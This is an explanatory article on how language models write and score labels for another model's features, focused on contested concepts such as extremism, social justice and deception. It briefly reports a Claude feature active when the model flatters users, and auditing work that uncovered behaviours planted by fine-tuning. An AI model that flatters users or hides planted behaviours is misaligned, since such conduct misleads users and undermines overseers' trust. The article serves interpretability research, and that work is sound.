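# When a language model labels another model's features on contested moral and political concepts

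## How one language model labels another model's features

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and at every layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers often split them into features, which are units that are active on some texts and inactive on others, and then ask a second language model to describe each feature in a few words. They call this description a label.

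Many feature labels are uncontroversial. If a feature is active on DNA sequences, anyone who reads the texts can see that "DNA sequences" is a good label. But if a feature is active on reports of a violent protest, or on disputes over who should pay more tax, the labelling model might choose "extremism", "activism", "fairness" or something blander. Extremism and fairness are contested concepts, meaning that competent speakers disagree about what the words mean or what falls under them. How far to trust such a label depends on how a model came to write it and what anyone did to test it. Both are easiest to see with uncontroversial features.

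### Features and sparse autoencoders

The model under study is called the subject model. Its smallest ready-made unit is the neuron, a single number in the middle of a layer. A neuron often responds to several kinds of text, which makes it hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own combination of neurons, and any one neuron takes part in many combinations.

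If that is right, the combination is what needs a label. Bricken and colleagues write the activity x at one point in a text as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature in the space of possible activity, each f is the strength of that feature at that point, and b is a constant. On any word, nearly all the f's are zero. The simplest feature is a single neuron, whose direction runs along one axis.

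To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the subject model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands and then rebuilds the original from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. The encoder is

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

and the decoder is

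x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The encoder subtracts a baseline b_pre from the activity x, uses the table of weights W_enc to compute one weighted sum per feature, and adds an offset b_enc. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. That leaves z, a list with one number per feature. The decoder works in the other direction. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder multiplies every column by that feature's activity, adds up the results, restores the baseline, and arrives at x̂, an approximation of x. Training makes the quantity

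‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the activity of all the features, which puts a price on each active one, and researchers set the price through λ. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, that drops the price and keeps only the k largest activities.

Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activity of GPT-4.

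Training an autoencoder doesn't attach words or meanings to its features. Each feature has only a number, a direction and a record of its activity on every token (a word or piece of a word). Bricken and colleagues learned that feature 2,937 concerns DNA by looking at the texts where it was active. A given model also has no fixed list of features to label, because the list depends partly on the size of the autoencoder the researchers choose to train. In their smallest autoencoder, with 512 features, a single feature covered base64, a scheme for writing computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three for base64: one mostly for the letters, one mostly for the digits, and one for strings that decode into readable text.

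### From activating examples to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline that shows each step clearly. A harmless feature, which the pipeline's prompts use as a worked example, can illustrate these steps. Its label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

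The pipeline starts by running ordinary text through the subject model and recording where each feature is active. The passages where a feature is active are its activating examples. For the football feature, these would include a passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski, where the feature is active on the words "tight end". Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens. Most features are active on less than a thousandth of such a sample. In one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the features were never active, so there were no activating examples to show a labeller.

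Next the pipeline picks 40 activating examples, cuts each to 32 tokens, puts markers around the active tokens and lists how strongly the feature activated on each. It sends these to the explainer, the language model that writes the label, with a request to describe what the marked parts have in common. Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as the explainer. The explainer has no access to the subject model's workings or to anything the subject model wrote.

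The wording of that request matters because it requires a short description and rules out lists of possible interpretations. When two descriptions fit the examples equally well, the explainer has to choose one, and the label doesn't record the other. The prompt also includes a sample answer. For three passages with the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", the recommended label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". "Idioms" describes the marked words, but "conveying positive sentiment" is a judgement about tone. Although that judgement is harmless for idioms, the explainer is in effect learning to add such judgements.

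The choice of examples also changes the label, even when the explainer and the feature stay the same. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is most active on the word "buffer". When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given examples from the whole range of activity, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this odder label predicted the feature much better. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They produced a clear label about food and leftovers, while the full range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that predicted almost nothing.

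### Testing the label

A label is a guess, so the pipeline tests it with a scorer, which is another language model or the same one in a new conversation. The scorer receives the label and some fresh text, but not the record of the feature's activity, and uses the label to predict where the feature is active. The test has three common versions.

In **simulation**, the scorer predicts the feature's activity on every token. Given the football label and the Gronkowski passage, it should predict high numbers for "tight" and "end" and zeros elsewhere. The score is usually the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activity, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0, the chance level, when they have no linear relation. Bricken and colleagues used a rank correlation instead, and gave a score of 0 to any label that led the scorer to predict the same number for every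 token.

**Detection** is a simpler task for the scorer, which reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the feature. The score is the share of right answers. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a scorer that guesses will get about half right. When the numbers are unequal, researchers use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages. In an early version of its pipeline, the research group EleutherAI tested each label on 50 active and 20 inactive passages. A scorer that always said yes would get 71 percent of those right, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

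In **fuzzing**, the scorer again works with individual words. It sees passages with some tokens between markers and judges whether the markers are in the right places. For the football feature, markers around "tight end" are right, while markers around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are wrong. Random guessing still scores 0.5 on balanced data.

Paulo and colleagues measured the chance level by giving the scorer labels that belonged to other features. The median score for these random labels was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. Real labels, tested on 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, had a median of about 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. A quarter of the random labels scored 0.57 or more on fuzzing, so a fuzzing score of 0.57 is very weak evidence that a label fits its feature.

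Even the football label is ambiguous. The worked example for detection lists a passage about a defensive end, a different football position, as not containing the feature, and a passage about tackles and guards as containing it. The worked example for fuzzing counts a marker on the "end" of "defensive end" as correct. Someone with only the label could reasonably answer either way about defensive ends, though nothing important depends on the answer. A more serious problem is that a label can score highly even when it is much too broad. Gao and colleagues point to a feature active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" for which the label "stop" still scored highly.

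### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and then to score the labels by simulation. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting.

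GPT-4 might have been a weak explainer, and human labellers did do better, or the neurons might have had no short description. Bricken and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation later that year, when they used Anthropic's Claude to label both neurons and SAE features from the same small model. The labels for SAE features predicted activity on unseen text far better than the labels for neurons. A human rater who did not know which were which found the same gap, and could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron. Paulo and colleagues then applied the method to millions of features in newer open models, and their SAE features also scored far higher than neurons.

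Nobody can label the features of an autoencoder that size by hand. The human rater in the Anthropic study rated 162 features and neurons, and an autoencoder like the one for GPT-4 has about 100,000 times as many. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million labels with Llama at $200. Testing the labels costs more. At the prices they list, fuzzing scores for all million would cost about $6,800, and token-by-token simulation about $187,000.

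There is no standard explainer. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the field and lists published sets of labels written by GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and several versions of Google's Gemini. Which company's model wrote a given label depends mostly on which project happened to study the subject model first.

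### What people do with labels

The simplest use of feature labels is search. Paulo and colleagues released their labels through Neuronpedia, a public reference site for features, where a researcher studying political violence, for example, can look for features whose labels mention it. The results depend on the explainer's word choice, so if the explainer wrote "activism" where the researcher would have written "extremism", a search for "extremism" will not find the feature.

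Labels also guide steering, in which a researcher raises or lowers a feature's activity to see how the subject model's output changes. With millions of features available, researchers often use labels to choose which ones to try. Labels serve the same purpose in auditing, the search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them for steering and auditing. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had planted. They also identified harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations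 of LLM Activations*, used a newer technique in auditing Claude Opus 4.6. It trains copies of the subject model to describe that model's activity.

### The return to neurons

Shone and Dunlap's choice of neurons over SAE features was part of a wider shift in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October, Cammarata made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent Chinese model, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. The 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two percentages come from different models, tools and measures, and Cammarata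 says the new one depends on how much weak activity one counts and on "what you view as 'one thing'".

A companion study from the same company, Goodfire, has firmer numbers. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and describe what they found. Given only the description, a judge model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is the easy case. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) held the rise in error at 2.9 percent across 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times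 as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Understanding what a large model is doing at a given word would therefore still mean reading a great many descriptions.

Neurons still need labels, just as SAE features do, and a label can miss what matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the output, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention John. Cammarata's essay gives a more political example, a neuron that responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around him. An explainer could label that neuron "Donald Trump", "Trump and associates" or "the MAGA movement", depending on how much of the weak activity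 it is shown and what it treats as a single concept.

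## What a label on a contested concept claims

The possible labels for Cammarata's Trump neuron differ in how many people they cover, but none expresses praise or condemnation. "Extremism", by contrast, names a topic and also conveys the judgment that somebody's views go beyond what is acceptable. The philosophical ideas of the essentially contested concept and the thick concept help explain such words, though both ideas have serious critics.

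### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, called a concept essentially contested if its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". In his opening example, two people who disagree about whether a painting is in oils or tempera presumably agree on what those words mean and can settle the matter by examining the paint, but if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they probably also disagree about what counts as art.

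His example is an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points and no judges. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each has supporters who think its strength matters most. The supporters can give reasons, and a brilliant performance sometimes wins over a wavering supporter of another team. But there is no general rule for deciding between them.

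Gallie drew seven conditions from this. The concept must credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and new circumstances must be able to change what counts as achieving it. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the concept. All sides must trace their use to an exemplar, an original example whose authority they accept. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

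One of Gallie's real examples is social justice, for which he found two descriptions in popular use, one he calls liberal and one he calls socialist. Under the liberal description, a just society gives people what they have earned. Under the socialist one, people cooperate to produce what a worthwhile life requires and share it among everyone who cooperates. A post arguing that workers should keep more of their pay could be about social justice under the liberal description, and a post demanding free school meals could be about it under the socialist one. If an explainer writes only "social justice", a reader can't tell which description it applied.

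The main objection is that a contested concept may just be a confused one. Perhaps "the champions" means the fastest bowlers to one crowd and the straightest bowlers to another, and they would stop arguing if they used two words. Gallie raised this problem himself, and Ernest Gellner and John Gray later pressed it against him. His answer is that if every team learned the game by imitating the same original team, the exemplar, they are rivals at one game, and new words wouldn't settle who plays it best.

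*Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) defends this answer using the example of Christianity. The Christian right and the Christian left in the United States both claim to be heirs to a tradition that includes the Bible and the life of Jesus. They are "fighting over who gets to keep the family silver", so they can't simply take separate names.

That works well for Christianity but badly for extremism. Hardly anyone wants to be the true heir of extremism, and it has no founding example that everyone who uses the word respects. The same is true of "deception". Evnine relaxes the achievement condition so that people may value the exemplar negatively, but his account still needs a tradition for them to contest. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's thesis, concludes that attempts to show that such concepts exist have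 "arguably failed". Pennanen proposes looking for contestedness in how people use a concept rather than in any special structure of the concept.

A contested word is an incomplete label on its own, even if Gallie's theory is wrong, because people still disagree about what it means. If Gellner is right about a particular word, it covers two concepts, and an explainer could remove the confusion by stating which one the label refers to. If Gallie is right, writing out the meaning still helps the reader, but some people will reject it as an account of what the word really means.

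### Thick concepts

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Thick concepts such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish" both evaluate and describe, whereas thin ones such as "good" and "bad" evaluate something while saying very little about what it is like. As Pekka Väyrynen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act selfish normally condemns it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put themselves ahead of others. Williams described such concepts as both "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on how things are, and "action-guiding", because when they do apply, that often gives someone a reason to act.

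Thickness may be a matter of degree. Samuel Scheffler pointed out that words like "just", "fair" and "rights" describe less than "cruel" does and more than "good" does. If so, "fairness" is a less informative label than "cruelty", even when people agree about what is fair.

Critics object that speakers usually convey the evaluation by using a thick word, but that it isn't part of the word's meaning. They point out, for example, that people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" don't like to say "Isolde is chaste", but are also reluctant to say that she isn't chaste or to ask whether she is. If the approval were just part of the statement, denying the statement or turning it into a question should remove the approval. The evaluation also seems to be absent from some sentences, as when someone complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes that it will be lewd next year.

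Those who think the evaluation is part of the meaning reply with sentences like "that was cruel, and not bad in any way for it", which sound contradictory. On their account of "chaste", someone who rejects the concept thinks nothing is chaste, and avoids even asking whether Isolde is chaste, because asking would imply that she might be. Väyrynen thinks the evaluation is normally in the background of what a speaker says, where it is hard to cancel outright but open to challenge.

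An explainer's choice of words matters on either view, since both sides accept that thick words normally convey an evaluation. The case of "chaste" shows that hedging doesn't remove the evaluation. If "extremism" behaves the same way, "possible extremism" and "non-extremist protest" still suggest that extremism is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports survey studies in which the disapproval in negative words such as "rude" was harder to cancel than the approval in positive ones such as "friendly".

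John McDowell argued that someone who didn't understand the evaluative point of a thick word couldn't predict how its users would apply it to new cases. If he is right, no neutral description that an outsider could learn would cover exactly the texts that people call extremist. "Calls for political violence" may be a better label than "extremism", but it would be a different label and might fit the feature's activity better or worse.

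### Four claims in one label

A label can include four separate claims: what the text is about (topic), which side it takes (stance), whether that is good or bad (evaluation), and what the feature does to the subject model's output (role).

A feature might be active on posts against a proposed wealth tax. The label "wealth tax" gives only the topic. "Opposition to a wealth tax" adds a stance, and "selfish opposition to a wealth tax" or "principled opposition to a wealth tax" also adds an evaluation. "Makes the model argue against a wealth tax" describes the feature's role in the model. An explainer that sees only the posts would be guessing at that role, because reading the posts can't establish it.

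A label that names only a topic can leave out what the system is representing about it. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole sentence isn't enough, because the system could represent it as something true or as something to bring about.

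The table gives one example of what each of four contested words could mean as a label.

| Label | Topic | Stance | Evaluation | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | Reports on a militant group | Posts backing the group's aims | The group's views are unacceptable | Output becomes more extreme |
| Discrimination | Court rulings on hiring | Posts demanding equal treatment | The unequal treatment is wrong | Output favours one group over another |
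| Social justice | Debates about welfare | Posts arguing for redistribution | The demands are just | Output argues for redistribution |
| Deception | Stories about fraudsters | Posts defending lies told to an enemy | Misleading people was wrong | Output misleads the user |

Contested words differ in how much of their meaning is descriptive and how much is evaluative. "Extremism" is mostly evaluative. A position is extreme only in relation to some centre, and that centre changes over time. Votes for women was once an extreme demand. If the explainer leaves the evaluation out, it has to write a more specific label, such as "militant groups" or "calls for violence", which is easier to check.

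"Discrimination" also has a neutral sense, as when an engineer says a detector discriminates between two signals. When the word is used in its moral sense, people often agree about who got what but disagree about whether it was wrong. One person may describe a hiring preference for an under-represented group as discrimination and another as a remedy for it. The label can also identify a feature's topic without specifying its role. Chalmers notes that a system might believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it might have this as a goal. "Discrimination" is a natural label in both cases, but someone auditing a lending model would need to know which one applies.

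Stance and evaluation are hard to separate in the phrase "social justice", because people who use it for their own demands usually mean to recommend those demands. Their opponents also use the phrase, sometimes with contempt. A feature that is active on both sides' posts has social justice as its topic but no stance on it.

The most serious mistake with a "deception" label would be to confuse the feature's topic with its role in the model's behaviour. Chalmers discusses a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters the user. He points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Conversely, a feature could be active on every story about a con artist and have nothing to do with whether the subject model misleads anyone. Finding a "deception" feature active therefore isn't by itself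 evidence that the model is lying.

### Extremist text and text about extremism

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the name of the city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name. A similar distinction applies to labels. Suppose a feature is active on a manifesto that calls for the violent overthrow of a government. The manifesto may not contain the word "extremism", and its author would probably reject the description. If the explainer labels the feature "extremism", it is using the word to give its own judgement of the text.

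If the feature is active on newspaper columns that call a political party extremist, the columnists are making the judgement, and an explainer can report it without agreeing by writing "accusations of extremism". If the feature is instead active on encyclopedia articles about extremist movements, the text is about extremism but may not accuse anyone in particular. A one-word label such as "extremism" doesn't distinguish these cases.

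A label that doesn't distinguish a concept from accusations or complaints about it can mislead anyone who uses the feature. A company looking for dangerous posts might flag every post that activates a feature labelled "extremism". If the feature responds to accusations of extremism, the company would flag posts by the accusers and miss an extremist manifesto. Similarly, a feature labelled "discrimination" might pick out complaints from people who have suffered it. A few more words in the label would prevent this, but the explainer is usually prompted to be brief.

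### What lacks a right answer

Some parts of a political label have right answers. The party of a text's author is usually on record. Readers can normally tell whether a post supports or opposes a bill, though sarcasm and vague wording make some cases difficult. Topic is mostly factual too, though the words for it can favour a side, as "gun rights" and "gun violence" do. Experiments can test what a feature does to the output, but describing the result may again require choosing among contested words.

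Deciding whether a post is an "attack" or "criticism", or whether a group is "extremist", requires choosing a standard and judging whether the text meets it. If the standard for extremism is support for political violence, most texts clearly meet it or clearly don't. But people disagree about which standard to use, and a labeller can't settle that disagreement by reading more activating examples.

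Two people can agree on every neutral fact about a text and still disagree about whether it deserves a condemning word. Philippa Foot argued that the facts can be enough to establish an evaluation. She claimed that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Perhaps a call for political violence is extremist in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a common reply. An argument of the same form leads from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd" and on to "this is bad in a certain way", yet many people accept the description and reject the condemnation. The reply may not be decisive, since a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one, but it does show that people who agree on the facts can disagree about the evaluation.

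One of them may still have missed a true answer, since many philosophers think that moral questions have true answers. But someone testing a label needs an answer that people on different sides would accept as a check on the explainer, and there often isn't one for the choice of standard or the evaluation. Plenty of labels are still wrong however the concept is understood, as "extremism" would be for a feature that is active on cake recipes.

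### Two descriptions of the same feature

Two papers by the political scientist Wendy Tam provide a real example. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it read 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. One feature she picked out, 9036, is active on what she calls "anti-administration rhetoric" about the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy. Another, 19268, is active on "voting rights and democracy framing". Her follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), describes 9036 as "anti-Biden attack rhetoric" and 19268 as "progressive legislative advocacy".

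These are almost certainly the same two features. Both papers describe the same set of tweets and an autoencoder for layer 18 with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time, though neither states outright that the autoencoder is the same. The same five feature numbers stand out in both papers, with the same split between the parties among each feature's thirty strongest tweets. An autoencoder normally starts training from random values, so a separately trained one would be very unlikely to give the same numbers to the same features.

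Tam read the thirty tweets on which each feature was most active, without using an explainer model, and calls the inspection "interpretive rather than automated". The different wordings therefore show how much one expert's descriptions of a feature can vary, not how language models disagree. Tam may well have meant them as shorthand for the same finding.

For feature 9036, the topic and the stance both change. "Anti-administration" means opposition to whoever is in office, and the tweets run from September 2016 to February 2023, which covers the end of Barack Obama's presidency, all of Donald Trump's first term and two years of Joe Biden's. A Democrat's 2018 tweet against Trump's immigration enforcement would be anti-administration but not anti-Biden. A Republican's tweet against Biden during the 2020 campaign would only be anti-Biden, since he hadn't yet taken office. Anyone with the autoencoder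 could check whether the feature is active on such tweets. The party records slightly support the newer wording, because all thirty of the strongest tweets are by Republicans, and a feature for opposition to any administration would probably have included some Democrats' tweets from the Trump years.

The newer description also changes the evaluation by adding "attack". A reader who agreed with the tweets might call them criticism, and neither the party records nor the feature's activity could prove that reader wrong. But political scientists often use "attack" to describe tone, as in "attack advertisement", without suggesting that the attack is unjust. The same tone can also occur with different stances, as in another feature, 7612, which Tam describes as active on "high-conflict rhetoric from both parties".

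The description of feature 19268 changes in almost the opposite way. The earlier version names a topic, voting rights and democracy, and leaves the stance mostly implicit. The later version makes the stance explicit ("progressive") and drops the topic. A Democrat's tweet urging the Senate to pass a bill on drug prices would fit "progressive legislative advocacy" even though it has nothing to do with voting rights. A tweet about long queues at polling stations would fit the earlier description even if it didn't mention legislation.

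The word "framing" also lets the label describe the tweets' claim without endorsing it. Democracy is one of Gallie's main examples of an essentially contested concept, and he notes that people usually use the word to express approval. "Democracy framing" means only that the tweets present their cause as a matter of democracy, whereas "defence of democracy" would have implied that they were right to do so.

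Neither description of either feature specifies the feature's role, and it would be a mistake to infer one from them. Tam raised feature 9036 in the base version of Llama, which had not had alignment training, and asked it to continue a sentence about federal diversity programmes. The passage she prints calls the programmes a joke and doesn't mention Biden.

A third feature shows that even the topic of a contested label can be too narrow. Tam describes the tweets that most strongly activate feature 12677 as "social justice advocacy on abortion and guns". Opponents of abortion also make their case in terms of justice, so the phrase reflects one side's usage. But the feature was also weakly active in the base model on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car, so the description is incomplete however one defines social justice.

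## How and why explainer models disagree

Tam's two sets of descriptions came from one person. Language models also describe the same feature in different ways. On Neuronpedia, the public reference site for features, one GPT-2 feature has the labels "descriptions of people and their actions" and "concepts related to social justice and inequality". Another entry has the labels "phrases related to political issues and positions" and "references to ethical dilemmas involving life and death situations".

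Both features come from sparse autoencoders that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small. Entries in this collection usually list a label by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one by its later model GPT-4o mini, so GPT-4o mini probably wrote "social justice and inequality" and "ethical dilemmas". This is uncertain because at least one Neuronpedia entry in the collection has a label by GPT-4 Turbo.

These features may not have one meaning, so it may not be possible to say which model was right. The people-or-justice feature is active on 2.1 percent of tokens and the politics-or-dilemmas feature on 3.4 percent, while most features in the web text that Paulo and colleagues used were active on less than 0.1 percent. "Social justice" could still be a good label if the feature were active on nearly every word of every article about inequality, but it seems more likely that the label describes only the strongest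 examples. "People and their actions" is common enough to account for the activity, but it would fit almost any news story.

A feature with more published evidence shows how this can happen. Neuronpedia gives it two labels, "phrases related to social activism and advocacy" and "clauses expressing moral or ethical principles related to individual rights and social responsibility". It also shows more than fifty of the feature's activating examples, and the active token is a comma in every one. The strongest examples are mostly moral or political, but they come from different sides. One recommends pursuing our own interests without hurting others, one criticises a privileged white woman for failing to grasp what liberation requires, and one complains about activist judges. The weaker examples include sentences about a catalyst, Sony televisions and the eurozone debt crisis. Both labels describe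 the subject matter of the strongest examples, and neither mentions commas.

When a feature responds to several different things, two explainers can each describe part of its activity correctly. They disagree because a short label can't cover all of it, and the feature may have no single true meaning.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Two labels for the same feature can differ in wording, breadth, topic, stance or evaluation. The table gives a GPT-2 feature from Bloom's collection for each kind of difference, omitting openers such as "terms related to" from the labels. For these features, the site records which explainer wrote which label.

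| Difference | Feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 5880, layer 7 | extremist groups or activities | extremism and extremist groups |
| Breadth | 8351, layer 7 | civil rights, equality, and discrimination, especially regarding transgender and weight-related matters | social justice and rights movements |
| Topic | 7818, layer 2 | societal norms and expectations, particularly around the concept of correctness | political correctness and its implications |
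| Stance | 7463, layer 7 | abortion and pro-life stances | pro-life and pro-choice ideologies |
| Evaluation | 3900, layer 2 | extremist militants or terrorist groups | militant groups and their activities |

Testing the features on more text could settle several of these disagreements. Feature 8351 could be tested on passages about a rights movement missing from GPT-3.5 Turbo's list, such as the disability rights movement. If the feature is active on them, "rights movements" is the better label. Feature 7463 needs a similar test with pro-choice texts. If it is active on texts from both sides, it responds to the topic, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is wrong to include a stance.

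Neuronpedia lists the tokens that each feature makes the subject model more likely to output next. The top token for feature 7818 is "correctness", followed by "orthodoxy", which fits the phrase "political correctness" better than societal norms in general.

Testing could resolve only part of the disagreement about feature 3900. "Militant groups" could include a militant trade union, which few people would call terrorist, so checking whether the feature is active on texts about unions would help to decide how wide the label should be. But if the feature is active only on texts about armed groups, readers could still disagree about whether to call those groups extremists.

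Real pairs of labels often combine these differences. For feature 9358 in layer 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "illegal or undocumented individuals" and GPT-4o mini wrote "undocumented immigrants". "Individuals" is broader than "immigrants". Many people reject calling a person "illegal" as a condemnation, while others defend it as a plain legal description.

These few hand-picked entries can't establish whether GPT-4o mini tends to avoid condemning words or favor them. It also dropped the reference to terrorism from feature 17 in layer 5, and gave that feature the same label as feature 3900. But it kept "extremism" for feature 5880, and for feature 14163 in layer 11 it used "social justice and inequalities" where GPT-3.5 Turbo had the blander "societal issues and disparities".

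They can't show why the explainers disagree either. An explainer may already tend to use some moral words before it is given any evidence, but it may also have been given different evidence. All the labels in the table are tagged *oai_token-act-pair*. Neuronpedia's page on the tag says that the explainer received a version of the prompt from OpenAI's 2023 neuron project, which the developer Johnny Lin adapted for newer models. The tag doesn't show that both explainers were given the same examples.

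### Changing only the explainer

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving two explainers identical examples. They picked features at random, aiming for about 250 from each of two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each read the ten passages on which a feature was most active and wrote a label. Gemini Flash then scored all the labels. In other experiments, the team kept the same explainer and changed the examples, or had a model reword the finished labels without changing their meaning.

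To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The between-feature variance, σ²_between, measures how much some features consistently score higher than others. The within-feature variance, σ²_within, measures how much a feature's score changes when the explainer changes. If feature A scores 0.8 and feature B scores 0.6 whichever model wrote the labels, the within-feature variance is zero and the ICC is 1. If A and B swap scores when the explainer changes, there is no stable difference between them and the ICC is zero or below. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC of 0.75 or above as good and one below 0.5 as poor.

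| What changed | Subject model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording only | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording only | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection scores mostly stayed the same when GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini Flash. Fuzzing scores were very unreliable, but the change of explainer may not be the cause, because reliability was just as poor when only the wording changed. The average fuzzing scores in the explainer experiment were between 0.52 and 0.56, barely above the chance level of 0.5. When nearly every feature scores about the same, there is little stable difference between features for the ICC to measure.

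Simulation is more informative about the explainers. Its ICC was 0.86 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B when only the wording changed, but fell to 0.57 and 0.44, respectively, when the explainer changed. The two explainers' labels must therefore often have differed in more than phrasing, though some of the difference could be in how much detail they gave, since GPT-4o mini tended to write longer labels.

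Even with detection, the choice of explainer affects which features look best. The two explainers' ten highest-scoring features had about one feature in common on Pythia-160M (2.6 times the chance level) and two or three on Apertus-8B (6.1 times). A researcher who studies only the best-explained features would therefore study mostly different ones depending on the explainer.

All these figures compare scores, but two labels with the same score can mean different things. If a feature is active on reports about an armed group, "militant groups" and "extremist groups" could both lead the scorer to pick exactly the right passages. Van der Ben and colleagues found a more extreme case when they experimented with different collections of text. For one Apertus-8B feature, the explainer wrote "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" after reading general web text, a label about the attribution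 of beliefs after reading Wikipedia, and one about assembly language after reading computer code. The detection scores were 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, respectively.

Comparing the words of the labels doesn't solve the problem, because labels that have nothing in common can also get a high similarity score. The team turned each label into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Labels by the two explainers had an average similarity of 0.85 on Pythia-160M and 0.84 on Apertus-8B, but the unrelated labels about headings, beliefs and assembly language also averaged 0.84.

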